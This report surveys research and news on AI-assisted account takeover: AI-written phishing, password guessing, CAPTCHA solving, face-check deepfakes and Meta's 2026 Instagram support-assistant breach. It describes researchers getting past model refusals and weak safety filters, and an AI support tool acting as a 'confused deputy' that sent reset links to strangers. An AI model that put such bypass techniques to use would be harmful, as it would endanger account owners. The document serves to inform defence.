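The researchers also asked 70 people in the United States to rate how suspicious emails were, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Half of them each read three AI-written phishing emails and two harmless ones, and the other half each read three real phishing emails and two from the same harmless set. None of them knew that AI had written any of the emails.

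| Group | Phishing emails | Harmless emails | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read AI-written phishing | 2.75 | 3.11 | −0.36 |
| Read real phishing | 4.44 | 2.83 | +1.61 |

The gap is the suspicion rating for phishing minus the rating for harmless email, so a large positive gap means that readers could tell the two apart. People who read real phishing could do this, but those who read AI-written phishing rated it slightly less suspicious than the harmless emails.

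The two gaps differ by 1.97 points, of which 1.69 comes from the phishing emails and 0.28 from the harmless ones. The two groups rated the harmless emails differently, either by chance or because of the other emails they read alongside them. The 1.97-point difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the test compared the gaps with each other, so it does not show that the −0.36 gap differs from zero. It is safe to conclude that readers found the AI emails much less suspicious than reported phishing, and no more suspicious than the harmless emails.

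Even this comparison may make the AI emails seem more convincing than they are, because the harmless emails came from the archive of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Twenty-year-old office messages between strangers are likely to look odd without context. They were rated around 3 on average, or "moderately" suspicious, which is high for harmless emails. The researchers also picked the 35 AI emails as representative examples, one for each combination of model and manipulation.

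The larger problem is that the people rating the emails weren't the targets. A stranger can judge whether an email looks personal, but not whether its details are true. The profiles contained about eight or nine distinct names of people, places or organisations, while the emails contained 17 to 50, most of them invented by the models. One AI email came from the supposed head of a football fan club. A real fan might know that no such person existed, or might be so pleased by the invitation that they never checked. We can't determine from the ratings which is more likely.

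The models' age has the opposite effect. All five, including GPT-4, date from 2023 or 2024, and current models would probably write better emails and invent less. They may also refuse more often, but the study didn't measure either change.

### When personal details backfire

We have some evidence on how recipients respond to details they can check. In *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 180 American workers supplied facts about their jobs, and GPT-4o used these to write phishing emails. The participants knew the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it.

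People chose to open the link 31.9% of the time when the model was given only their workplace. The rate was 36.4% when the model was also given their name and job title, 36.3% when their responsibilities were added, and 43.0% when a coworker's name and a shared project were added as well. Only the 43.0% rate was clearly different from the 31.9% rate. When a named sender mentioned the coworker, the rate was 47.3%. This fits the 2005 experiment, in which a friend's name accounted for the whole effect, but here the model chose the senders, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the sender from that of the other details.

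Participants made 329 comments about personal details, giving them as a reason to believe a message in 220 and as a reason to doubt it in 109. Wrong details made messages less convincing. One participant distrusted a message that told them to bring their lesson plans because they didn't do lesson plans. Others were suspicious because such a request would normally have come by phone or through Microsoft Teams.

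An attacker who uses AI to guess facts about people will get some of them wrong. GPT-4 missed about one label in seven in the Reddit experiment on attribute inference, and the agent in the 2024 trial sometimes profiled the wrong person. The study that used correct facts supplied by workers probably overstates what an attacker would gain from a guessed profile, but it may understate what a current model could do with a correct one.

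Among participants who wouldn't open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% for the least detailed emails to 28% for the most detailed, while the share who would simply delete it rose. This matters to employers because deleting an email without reporting it doesn't alert anyone else to the threat.

### Refusals and filters

The commercial models in the Instagram study usually refused direct requests for phishing, but the researchers could overcome the refusals by varying the requests. Of 1,750 variations tried on GPT-4, 82% produced a phishing email. In 2024, Heiding and colleagues also met refusals and overcame them, and their models never refused to research a target. They point out that a good phishing email and a legitimate one may differ only in the sender's intent, so a model that refused everything suspicious would also refuse a lot of ordinary work.

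Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues then tested separate filters that screen requests before they reach a model. With default settings, three freely available filters caught only 19.2% (WildGuard), 12.1% (ShieldGemma) and 0% (Llama Guard) of the malicious requests. After the researchers gave them a description of this kind of attack, they caught 96.0%, 84.3% and 92.7%. Also asking the filters to set out evidence for each judgment improved WildGuard slightly but made the other two worse. These rates cover only malicious requests, so they don't measure how much legitimate use the stricter filters would block.

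The researchers also trained their own classifier, which caught 96% of the malicious requests in its test set with no false alarms. This test was easier than real use would be, because all the malicious requests were derived from the same 35 originals and the harmless ones came from Enron emails. A filter in real use would have to let through harmless requests that look much more like the attack than an old office memo does, such as one for help with a birthday message based on a friend's posts.

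Models can also screen emails for phishing. In the 2024 trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. Because the trial included so few legitimate emails, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which would make the filter unusable for most people.

### From ratings to stolen accounts

These studies measured different outcomes, and success on one doesn't guarantee success on another. The Instagram study measured how suspicious an email looked to strangers. Participants in the study by Francia and colleagues said they would open the link 36.9% of the time, even though they knew the messages were simulated phishing. That strongly suggests such answers don't predict behaviour. The trials by Heiding and Czybik recorded real clicks, and only the 2005 experiment measured whether people gave up their passwords.

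The drop between these stages can be steep. *Social Phishing* cites a survey in which about 19% of people said they had clicked a link in a phishing email, but only 3% admitted giving up financial or personal information. The true share could be higher, because people may not admit this or even know it happened. Click counts can also be too high, because software sometimes does the clicking, as it may have done for SNAP_R.

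None of the trials went as far as taking over an account, a step that multi-factor authentication or a passkey might have stopped. Even so, BIFOLD (2026), a Berlin research institute that took part in the 7,700-person trial, advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts, and to limit in advance the damage any one account can do.

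## Can AI break passwords, CAPTCHAs and identity checks?

Phishing depends on fooling the account's owner, but an attacker can also attack the defences directly by guessing a password, solving a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from software) or faking a face. The evidence is strongest for CAPTCHAs, where several teams have tested AI on thousands of puzzles and found that it solves many of them. The evidence on passwords is also good, because researchers could test their guesses on millions of real leaked passwords, but AI improves only modestly on the guessing software criminals already had. The evidence on face checks is limited to a few small experiments and a press report.

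### Guessing passwords

According to *Pass2Edit*, a 2023 paper on password guessing, 65% of top sites limit the rate of login attempts or lock the account after too many. This makes passwords hard to guess on those sites' live login pages, because an attacker gets only a few tries.

These limits don't apply to a stolen password file. Sites normally store a hash of each password, a scrambled version that nobody can directly unscramble. A thief can hash guesses on a private computer and look for matches without the site detecting the failed attempts. Conventional software can check billions of guesses per second, according to *PassGAN* (Hitaj, 2017). Most research concerns stolen files, but *A Survey on Password Guessing* (2022) points out that these are a danger only after a leak, while guessing at the login page threatens any service whose users have weak passwords.

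Conventional password-guessing software starts from lists of common passwords and varies them with hand-written rules, such as replacing letters with similar-looking digits. PassGAN was an early attempt to replace the rules with a neural network that learned patterns from leaked passwords. *Bridging the Gap* (2024), a survey of hacking research, reports that PassGAN and a conventional tool together matched 51% to 73% more passwords than the tool alone. Some of that gain may come from having a longer list of guesses.

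Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari (2026), in *PassGPT+*, made a fairer comparison by giving each method the same number of guesses. They adapted GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to passwords that leaked from the site RockYou in 2009. They measured how many of 2.4 million other passwords from the same leak each method guessed.

| Guesses | Conventional tool | Adapted GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0095% | 0.0093% |
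| 100,000 | 0.092% | 0.085% |
| 1 million | 0.69% | 0.78% |
| 10 million | 4.65% | 5.66% |
| 100 million | not reported | 22.53% |

The conventional tool matched as many passwords as the AI, or slightly more, up to 100,000 guesses, but at ten million the AI matched about 22% more. Learned methods have improved since PassGAN, which matched only 6.73% with 100 million guesses. The adapted model kept 79% of its success rate on passwords from a 2020 leak, so people's password habits had not changed much in a decade.

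The comparison probably makes the AI look better than it is. The conventional tool used one of its standard rule sets, and an experienced attacker might choose better ones. A language model also takes much longer to produce each guess, so the conventional tool could try far more in the same time. But the low success rates at the top of the table understate how well both methods work, because the researchers removed from the test every password that also appeared in the training data. This took out the most popular passwords, which an attacker would try first.

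### Guessing one person's password

Live logins don't allow a million attempts, so general guessing of this sort is of little use against a particular social media account. An attacker does better by knowing something about the owner. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that LLMs could help by collecting personal details from social media and producing the passwords that someone with those details is most likely to choose. An attacker might also use these details to answer the security questions that some services ask.

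There is good evidence that AI can guess passwords. In *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, Zou, An and Wang (2025) trained LLMs on leaked passwords and gave them personal information about each user. Within 100 guesses, the models found the passwords of 12.54% to 31.63% of ordinary users, depending on the dataset. This was 15% to 46% more than the best earlier method, which found more than two thirds as many passwords without an LLM. The tests used leaked data and had no lockouts, whereas many sites would block an attacker long before the hundredth guess.

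General skill with language is not enough to guess passwords well. *When Intelligence Fails* (Rehman, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gave three LLMs the names, birthdates and hobbies of 20,000 invented people without training them on any passwords. Even the best found under 1.5% of the passwords in ten guesses, while conventional methods found 17% to 31%. This is weak evidence, because the models were tiny, the passwords were also invented, and the paper gives two different scores for the same rule-based method. Still, the result fits with the other studies, in which all the successful models had learned from leaked passwords.

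A leaked password can also help an attacker guess the same person's passwords on other sites, because many people adapt an old password by shortening it, or by swapping one animal's name for another and keeping the digits. *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors* (Li and Wang, 2026) tested a neural network that used each person's leaked password from one site to guess their different password on another. Within 100 guesses, it succeeded for 25.40% of ordinary users and 10.26% of security-conscious ones. Earlier models could already do this, and the network's improvement over the best of them was again moderate, at between 9% and 28%.

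### Credential stuffing

Li and Wang cite studies in which 20% to 59% of users had reused a password unchanged. This is understandable when the average person has 80 to 107 accounts. Credential stuffing exploits this reuse by automatically trying leaked usernames and passwords on other services. It requires no guessing and no AI. Lockouts do little to stop it because the attacker may need only one attempt per account.

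Among people whose password has leaked, if 20% to 59% reuse it exactly and an attacker can guess a quarter of the others' passwords within 100 attempts, then 40% to 69% are exposed on any site without other protection. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different groups of people. A separate random password for each site removes the weakness.

AI can help with tasks that support credential stuffing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an operator who used Claude to improve software that collected leaked logins for security cameras. Some of the logins came from Telegram groups that share "stealer logs", the records of logins that malware has copied from infected computers. The operator was already a skilled developer with access to commercial databases of breached data, and Claude mainly made existing software easier to maintain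 and search. Anthropic banned the account and could not confirm that the operator got into any cameras.

This case shows that people who trade in stolen logins use LLMs. It is only indirect evidence about social media, although a similar collection of logins could be used against any service.

### Solving CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. On a social network, it mainly protects against bulk abuse, such as registering thousands of fake accounts, scraping profiles or trying millions of leaked logins. It does little to stop an attacker who wants one particular account, because that person can solve the puzzle by hand.

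CAPTCHA designers have repeatedly had to replace their puzzles as software improved, moving from distorted text to grids of photographs to small logic games. The latest puzzles were hard for AI until recently. In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* tested 20 modern types, and people solved 93.3% of the puzzles while every AI agent fell far short. A few months later, Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* that their agent had solved 1,577 of 2,600 puzzles of 26 types, or 60.7%. In *CAPTURE* (2025), 11 vision models still did worse than people on puzzles based on those of 31 vendors.

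By early 2026 some CAPTCHA puzzles no longer stopped AI models. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* that leading models always chose the right animal from a set of pictures and solved 80% to 90% of "Bingo" puzzles, in which the user swaps two squares of a grid to complete a line.

Other puzzles remain harder for AI. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested 4,000 puzzles of 20 types. People solved 94.1%, while three commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic solved between 49.4% and 69.2%. A small open model that the researchers trained for the task solved 71.7%, up from 11.4% before training. The untrained model's main problem was that it usually failed to submit an answer. Low scores can therefore reflect difficulty using web pages, which seems easier to fix than an inability to recognise what is in a picture.

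Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, looked at what makes CAPTCHAs harder for AI. They tested eight models on ten types of puzzle, first on clean pages, then on pages with distracting content, and then with harder versions of five of the types. In a further test, on eight types, a correct answer counted only if the clicks and drags leading to it were consistent with genuinely solving the puzzle. These are the results for the three best models:

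| Model | Clean page | Distracting page | Harder puzzles | Actions also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |

Distraction made little difference to GPT-5.4 and a moderate difference to the other models. Difficulty mattered much more. Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly 98% of the ordinary versions of the same five puzzle types but only 62.0% of the harder ones. Checking the models' actions lowered its score even more and put Gemini first. This suggests that how a visitor solves a puzzle is better evidence of whether they are human than the answer is. But the checks were the researchers' own simplified rules, and the models had no particular reason to act like a person, whereas an attacker would have one.

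Liu and colleagues tried to design puzzles that AI can't solve. Their 27 new types involve tasks such as tracking motion, interpreting shadows and dragging pieces into place. People solved 98.8% of them in an average of 31 seconds. The best AI agent solved 5.9%, and running it cost $3,122. The low AI scores are partly a result of selection, because the researchers kept only types that people found easy and that an AI model had failed more than 70% of the time. The scores are also for models from late 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

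### What a solving rate means

A CAPTCHA that stops half of all bots may sound useful, but Liu and colleagues call a 50% pass rate a critical failure, because a bot can simply try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, a bot would succeed at least once in five attempts 97% of the time. If the chance is 5.9%, it would do so 26% of the time and would need about 17 attempts on average for one success.

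Real attempts aren't fully independent. If they were, an earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' trained model, which solved 70.5% of puzzles at the first attempt, would have solved 99.8% within five. It solved 86.0%, because it kept failing the same puzzles. A site can also treat repeated failures as a sign of a bot, which may work better than making the puzzles harder. People already fail about 6% of the time, and harder puzzles would shut out more of them, especially those with disabilities.

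Sites increasingly judge visitors by reputation and show a puzzle only as a fallback. *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026) reports that free models solved 58% of one type of puzzle in Google's reCAPTCHA, the most widely used service, and 43.5% of another. Sivakorn and Gottlieb think the puzzles are now the weakest part of reCAPTCHA.

Attackers could already pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, so AI was never essential for getting past them. *COGNITION* (2025) reports that commercial solving services, known as CAPTCHA farms, have begun to combine AI models with human workers. AI probably makes these services faster and cheaper, which matters to someone opening fake accounts in bulk. There is much less published evidence on how often attackers use these services against social networks.

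### Face checks

A face check during account recovery must confirm that the face belongs to the account's owner and that the person is really there. In October 2024, Meta began testing video selfies for people locked out of Facebook or Instagram. Its software compares the selfie with the account's profile pictures, according to Malwarebytes' *Upload a video selfie to get your Facebook or Instagram account back* (2024). Face-matching software generally turns each face into a set of numbers and accepts the pair if the two sets are similar enough.

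Checking a user's face against their profile pictures has an obvious weakness, because those pictures are often public and show an attacker exactly which face to imitate. Malwarebytes points out that the pictures may also be old or flattering. Matching software has to allow for that to recognise the real owner, which may make it easier for a good fake to pass.

Matching alone would accept a photograph of the owner, so services add a liveness check. This can be passive, where software looks for signs of fakery in the video, or interactive, where the user has to turn their head or make a gesture. Services still need matching, because a liveness check alone would accept any living person. Attackers can hold a picture or a screen up to the camera, use a deepfake to put the owner's face over their own in real time, or replace the camera's video with another, which is called injection. Checks that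 look for a photograph or mask in front of the camera may miss an injected video. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) cites two recent European standards, ETSI TS 119 461 and CEN/TS 18099, as reasons for services to look for other evidence.

Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, measured how well liveness checks detect live face swaps. They ran 108 video sessions with six participants, 24 impersonated identities and two publicly available face-swapping programs. An existing deepfake detector scored 0.878 when participants sat still and averaged 0.988 when they made gestures on request. Gestures that moved the head seemed to help most, while facial expressions brought no clear improvement.

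These scores are AUC values, which give the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine video. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The detector therefore ranked about one pair in eight the wrong way round when the person sat still, and about one in 80 when they gestured.

An AUC does not measure the share of fakes that get through, which depends on how suspicious a video must be before the service rejects it. A stricter setting also rejects more genuine users, which gives platforms a reason to be lenient. If a service wrongly rejected 1% of genuine users, it would turn away 10,000 of every million who asked for their accounts back, and many of them might have no other way to prove who they were.

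The experiment also used only six people and two programs, so it can't show how a platform's own check would perform against a better-equipped attacker. Firc and colleagues note that passive detectors perform poorly on fakes made by unfamiliar methods, so current scores may not hold for future fakes.

A phone's motion sensors might provide evidence that doesn't depend on the picture. People move the phone slightly when they take a selfie, so an attacker who injects a video would also have to fake matching movements. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics* tested this with 375 recordings from 30 people. The movements distinguished one user from another with an equal error rate of 1.07%, which is the rate of both wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections at the setting where the two are equally common. But all the comparisons used the same device and the same session, whereas account recovery often happens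 because the owner has a new phone. The researchers have yet to test the idea against real injection attacks.

MacRumors (2026) reported that AI had beaten the selfie check in some of that year's Instagram takeovers. However, according to *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (Muncaster, 2026), the cause Meta confirmed was a failure to verify email addresses during password resets.

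## How did attackers use Meta's AI support assistant to take Instagram accounts?

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over as many as 20,225 Instagram accounts because an AI-assisted recovery tool sent password reset links to email addresses not linked to the accounts. They did not need the owners' passwords or malware, and they did not have to deceive an employee of Meta, Instagram's owner. Meta described the cause in letters to US state authorities, but security specialists and some victims dispute parts of its explanation, including how much the AI contributed.

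### A faster way back into a lost account

Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), a blog post of December 4, first described the assistant, which Meta was testing on Facebook. Meta had long faced criticism for offering little human help to people who lost their accounts. On March 19, 2026, it began a global rollout and promised replies in under five seconds in most cases (Meta, 2026). The assistant could answer questions, reset passwords and change profile settings, but Meta said some of these actions would come to Instagram only in "the future".

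Meta also began offering the assistant to people who could not log in, starting with some cases in the United States and Canada. Helping these users is especially risky because a locked-out owner is hard to tell from a thief until the service checks who they are.

Easier recovery has benefits. Meta reported that the relative success rate of recovering hacked accounts in the United States and Canada rose by more than 30% during 2025, though it didn't publish the rate itself. After the takeovers, Meta credited its AI agents with this improvement, but the assistant was still being tested when Meta first published the figure, so it probably contributed little.

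### Six weeks of takeovers

Meta's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) gives April 17 as the start of the breach and May 31 as the day Meta discovered it. Hackers may have known about the flaw since March, according to a report by 404 Media, the news site that broke the story, cited in MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026).

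Two versions of the same New York Times story give different dates for the hackers' discovery. The version quoted in GigaLaw's *Hackers Exploit Instagram Bug to Change Passwords for 34,000 Accounts* gives March. The version by Isaac and Tan (2026), *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, gives May, although its photo caption gives March. May is hard to reconcile with Meta's start date of April 17.

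On May 31, instructions for the attack spread on the messaging service Telegram, and takeovers increased. The hijacked accounts included those of the cosmetics retailer Sephora, the Obama White House (inactive since 2017) and John Bentivegna, the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that hijackers briefly defaced the two government accounts with pro-Iranian images and messages. Posts on the Obama account mocked President Trump, and posts on Bentivegna's compared the war in Iran to the Vietnam War.

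The hack of the Obama account is the best-known takeover but one of the less certain examples of the flaw. Meta confirmed the hack but disputed that the attacker had used this flaw, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. The Times story does not settle the question, because the version that GigaLaw quotes lists the account among those affected and the other version does not.

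Many of the hijackers wanted usernames to sell, although the political posts got the attention. They advertised common first names and the names of countries, and claimed to have taken short names worth more than half a million dollars in all. According to internal Meta documents seen by Isaac and Tan, hijackers took and changed the usernames of more than 3,500 accounts, about one in six of those they entered, which suggests that usernames were a major target.

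Much less is known about the other accounts. The hijackers could have read the owners' private messages. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to users, warned that the hijackers might also have reached linked Facebook and Threads accounts.

### The missing check

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains the failure. It describes the tool, High Touch Support, as an AI-assisted system for people locked out of Instagram. Users could ask it to email them a password reset link. The system should have sent the link only to an address already on the account, but it did not check whether the address it was given matched, so it would send a link to an address supplied by a stranger.

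A reset link is evidence of ownership only if it goes to the email address the platform has on file, because the owner controls that inbox. Without a check that the addresses matched, opening the link proved only that the person asking could read their own email.

MacRumors reported that Meta also seemed to treat a familiar location as a sign of ownership. Location is useful supporting evidence, but it cannot replace the email check, because attackers can disguise their location and account owners often reveal their home town on their profiles.

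Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) called Meta's assistant a "confused deputy", a computer security term from the 1980s for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has no right to it. The assistant seemed to have permission to change accounts but no reliable way of verifying who was making a request. A hotel receptionist who cuts room keys without checking the guest list makes the same mistake. The remedy is to allow each action only if the person asking is entitled to it, even when the program itself has permission.

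### Did anyone trick the AI?

Experts interviewed for Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* called the attack a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker's text leads a model to act against its developer's instructions. The article gives the earlier example of a car dealership's chatbot that someone manipulated into selling an SUV for $1. Meta rejects this explanation and told Nebraska that the tool "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". Its spokesman Andy Stone also blamed back-end checks rather than the AI agent.

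Meta is probably right that the immediate cause was a missing check rather than the AI model. In the published examples, hackers plainly asked for a service the tool was built to provide, and they apparently did not have to argue the model out of a rule. An ordinary web form with the same missing check would have sent the same links. Meta also planned to repair the check, not the model, which fits its explanation.

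Still, "functioned as intended" is a generous description, because Meta connected the tool to a system that could unlock accounts and did not catch the missing check before strangers could use it. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had let the model take privileged actions without privileged access controls. This criticism holds even if the model never misunderstood a request.

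Hackers claimed that the assistant attached a new email address to the victim's account, but Meta's letter mentions only a reset link sent to an outside address. If the assistant could change an account's details for anyone who asked, the fault was larger than Meta described. No outside investigator has published an examination of the code. Meta has a financial reason to defend its AI, since its shares fell more than 5% after the news.

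The disagreement affects which repair would be sufficient. A company can add a missing check to ordinary code and test it. But if attackers can manipulate a model with their wording, better instructions to the model may fail against a new wording. Requiring the check in code that the model cannot override would address both problems.

Human support staff can be deceived too, which casts doubt on The Next Web's argument that a human agent would have checked the caller's identity first. In the 2020 Twitter hijacking, attackers talked several employees into giving up their logins. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots and human support staff are both open to persuasion. The two attacks differed more clearly in scale. The Twitter attackers targeted 130 accounts before the company stopped them, while the flaw at Meta let strangers into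 thousands over six weeks. Automating account recovery carries this danger with or without a language model.

### How many accounts did attackers take?

The published totals count different things.

| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 34,000 | Accounts affected by the flaw | Internal Meta documents, via Isaac and Tan |
| 20,225 | Accounts that someone probably entered without permission after a password reset | Meta's filing in Maine |
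| More than 3,500 | Accounts whose usernames hijackers took and changed | Internal Meta documents, via Isaac and Tan |

The first two figures are compatible. According to GigaLaw's headline, the hackers changed the passwords of 34,000 accounts, and Isaac and Tan report that they breached 20,000 of those. The hackers presumably did not get into the other 14,000 or so.

Meta counted users whose passwords were reset through the tool, who had not turned on 2FA, and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. Some may have been the real owners using the tool properly, so Meta called its Nebraska count an upper bound. SecurityWeek applied the same reasoning to the national filing and concluded that the true total could be lower. It is better to treat the figure of 20,225 as a maximum for the accounts that fit Meta's definition, although *this week in security* gave it as a minimum. The figure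 excludes any takeovers before April 17 or after May 31, and any takeovers of accounts that had 2FA.

Most of the victims may have lived outside the United States. Meta reported 37 victims in Nebraska and 30 in Maine, which together have about 3.4 million people. If the rest of the country had the same rate, there would be about 6,700 American victims, or a third of the total. This estimate is rough because 67 victims is a small sample and two small states may not be typical of the country.

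### Did two-factor authentication stop the attack?

Meta says the attackers could change a password but could not log in if the owner had 2FA, because they lacked the second factor. The hackers who released a video of the attack said the same, according to Krebs on Security. They had no obvious reason to play down their success, so this is fairly good evidence. Krebs on Security concluded that even codes sent by text message, the weakest form of 2FA Instagram offers, would probably have blocked the attack.

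Meta's total of 20,225 accounts does not show whether hijackers took any accounts with 2FA, because the company left those accounts out of the count.

2FA may not always have stopped the attack. Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, said that hijackers took a secondary account of hers with a four-letter username even though it had 2FA, according to Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*. MacRumors reported that the attack seemed to bypass 2FA in some cases, but gave no example.

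Wong is a credible witness, but her account may have been taken through a different attack. Malwarebytes mentioned reports of a second method of manipulating the assistant, and thieves who want a four-letter username can also use other methods, including SIM swaps. 2FA most likely stopped nearly all attempts that relied on the missing email check. If it protected all of the roughly 14,000 accounts that the hackers failed to enter, it protected about 40% of those affected. Nobody has published the actual share.

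Even a failed attack could inconvenience the owner by changing the password. Wong's main account also had its password changed without her knowledge, and she told Reuters it took her five to ten minutes to get the account back.

### Did attackers fake video selfies?

Meta may have asked for a selfie during some recovery requests. Its December 2025 post listed an optional selfie video among its new recovery methods. MacRumors reported that attackers had used AI to get past such checks, and Malwarebytes reported that they had apparently made deepfake videos from the victims' own Instagram pictures.

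Attackers may have faked victims' faces to pass Meta's selfie check, but the evidence is thin. Neither article names a victim whose face was faked or reports a test of the check, and Meta's letter and notice to users do not mention selfies. The missing email check is enough to explain the takeovers, including that of a company account such as Sephora's, which has no single owner's face to match.

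The claim that deepfakes defeated account recovery is therefore unconfirmed. Meta could settle the question by publishing how many of the affected accounts went through a selfie check and how many of the selfie videos it later judged to be fake.

### Repairs

Meta disabled the tool on May 31, the day it discovered the attacks. It also removed the faulty code from service and cancelled the reset links the tool had already sent. Affected users had to pass a security check and choose a new password. Meta promised to correct the email check before relaunching the tool, and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. A week later, it told users that it had fixed the bug.

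Users reported new takeovers after Stone announced on June 1 that Meta had resolved the issue. According to Android Authority, members of a Telegram channel claimed that Meta had only removed a button and that the weakness behind it remained. *Hackers continue to exploit Meta's AI agents* (Hutchinson, 2026) also described reports on June 3 that the attack still worked.

These reports are difficult to judge because people who sell stolen accounts benefit if buyers think the supply will continue. Meta was also sending password reset notices to people it was trying to protect, which could have looked like a new attack. But Wong reported that hijackers took her secondary account after Meta announced the fix. If she is right about the timing, either the fix was incomplete or the hijackers had another method.

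The internal documents show that Meta decided to pause only one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password, and to leave all other ways of reaching its AI support assistant open. This is consistent with Meta's view that one faulty connection had caused the breach. But the decision was safe only if no other connection had the same fault, and if Meta made it in the first days of June, it had not yet finished its review.

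Meta does not appear to have announced a relaunch of the paused chat. Its undated product page, *Customer support*, still advertises password resets and help for some locked-out users in the United States and Canada, but it may describe other parts of the service or be out of date.

### What Meta had to disclose

State breach notification laws in the United States required Meta to tell the authorities what had happened. Stone had declined to say how many accounts the hackers took, but the number became public through Maine's website a few days later. These filings are the main reason outsiders can check any of the press reports.

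The laws were less useful for warning victims quickly. Meta wrote to the states five days after discovering the attacks. Its notice to users is dated June 12, and Maine's record lists June 19 as the notification date there. Many users learned of the problem sooner because Meta required them to reset their passwords. The notice advised users to turn on 2FA and watch for phishing. According to the Maine filing, Meta did not offer identity theft protection.

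The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, also requires companies to report serious breaches to a regulator, normally within 72 hours, and to keep records of them. The Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta under this law, applied these duties in its December 2024 decisions on an earlier Facebook breach, described in its *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)*. It fined Meta €251 million. The security news site teiss reported that €8 million of this was for an incomplete breach notice and €3 million for poor records. The other €240 million was for failing to build data protection into the system and for processing more data than necessary.

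If the regulator took the same approach to the Instagram takeovers, Meta's main risk would be the design of the recovery tool rather than the wording of its notices. The regulator does not appear to have opened an inquiry into the takeovers.

No one has reported a lawsuit over the takeovers, and an earlier case suggests that victims would have difficulty in court. In her *Class Action Complaint* (2024), Sara Isgur accused Meta of breaking its contract with users by letting hackers take hundreds of thousands of Facebook accounts. In January 2026, a federal judge dismissed all the claims because the plaintiffs had not identified a promise in Meta's terms that the company had broken, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026). He allowed them to file a more specific complaint.

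Instagram victims would have one advantage over the Facebook users, because Meta has admitted that its own system sent the reset links to the wrong people. They would probably still need to show that this broke a specific promise or legal duty. They might also struggle to prove what they lost, since Meta cannot say what the hijackers looked at.

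## How much account takeover is due to AI?

Nobody knows what share of account takeovers is due to AI. Meta could count the victims at Instagram because the attackers used one faulty tool, but many victims of other takeovers can't say how the thief got in. Official statistics also mix stolen social media accounts with stolen bank accounts, fake adverts and much else. Most of the known causes are older than LLMs and work without them, though AI probably saves many attackers time.

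### What the totals count

The main American figures come from two government agencies and a charity. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. The Federal Trade Commission's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) covers fraud reports from the public. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2026 Trends in Identity Report* (2026) draws on 6,188 people who contacted the charity. For Britain, The Record's *UK account-hack losses surge as new reporting system exposes hidden cases* gives City of London Police figures from Report Fraud, the national reporting service.

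| Source | Period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | 2025 | Complaints of account takeover, mainly linked to fake bank support | About 4,700 complaints, $359.7 million lost |
| FTC | 2025 | Losses to scams that began on social media | $2.1 billion |
| Identity Theft Resource Center | April 2025 to March 2026 | Social media accounts among the takeovers its clients described | 229 of 2,512 |
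| The Record | April 2025 to March 2026 | British reports of hacked email, social media and other online accounts | 44,355 reports, £6.3 million lost |

Only the charity's figure isolates stolen social media accounts, and it is tiny.

Losses in the FBI's account takeover complaints averaged about $76,500. In Britain, 2,325 victims of account hacking reported a financial loss, averaging about £2,700. The gap suggests that the two figures describe different crimes, and that most of the accounts in the American total held money. The FBI also gives each complaint only one crime type, so it would probably count a fake investment sold through a stolen Facebook account as investment fraud.

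Most of the scams in the FTC's total did not require a stolen account. More than 40% of the people who lost money had ordered something they saw in an advert, and fake investments accounted for $1.1 billion. The FTC warns that scammers hack accounts to cheat the owners' friends, but gives no figure for this. *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (Security Boulevard, 2026) reports that scams that began on Facebook caused $794 million in losses, the most of any platform, but this does not show that the most accounts were stolen there.

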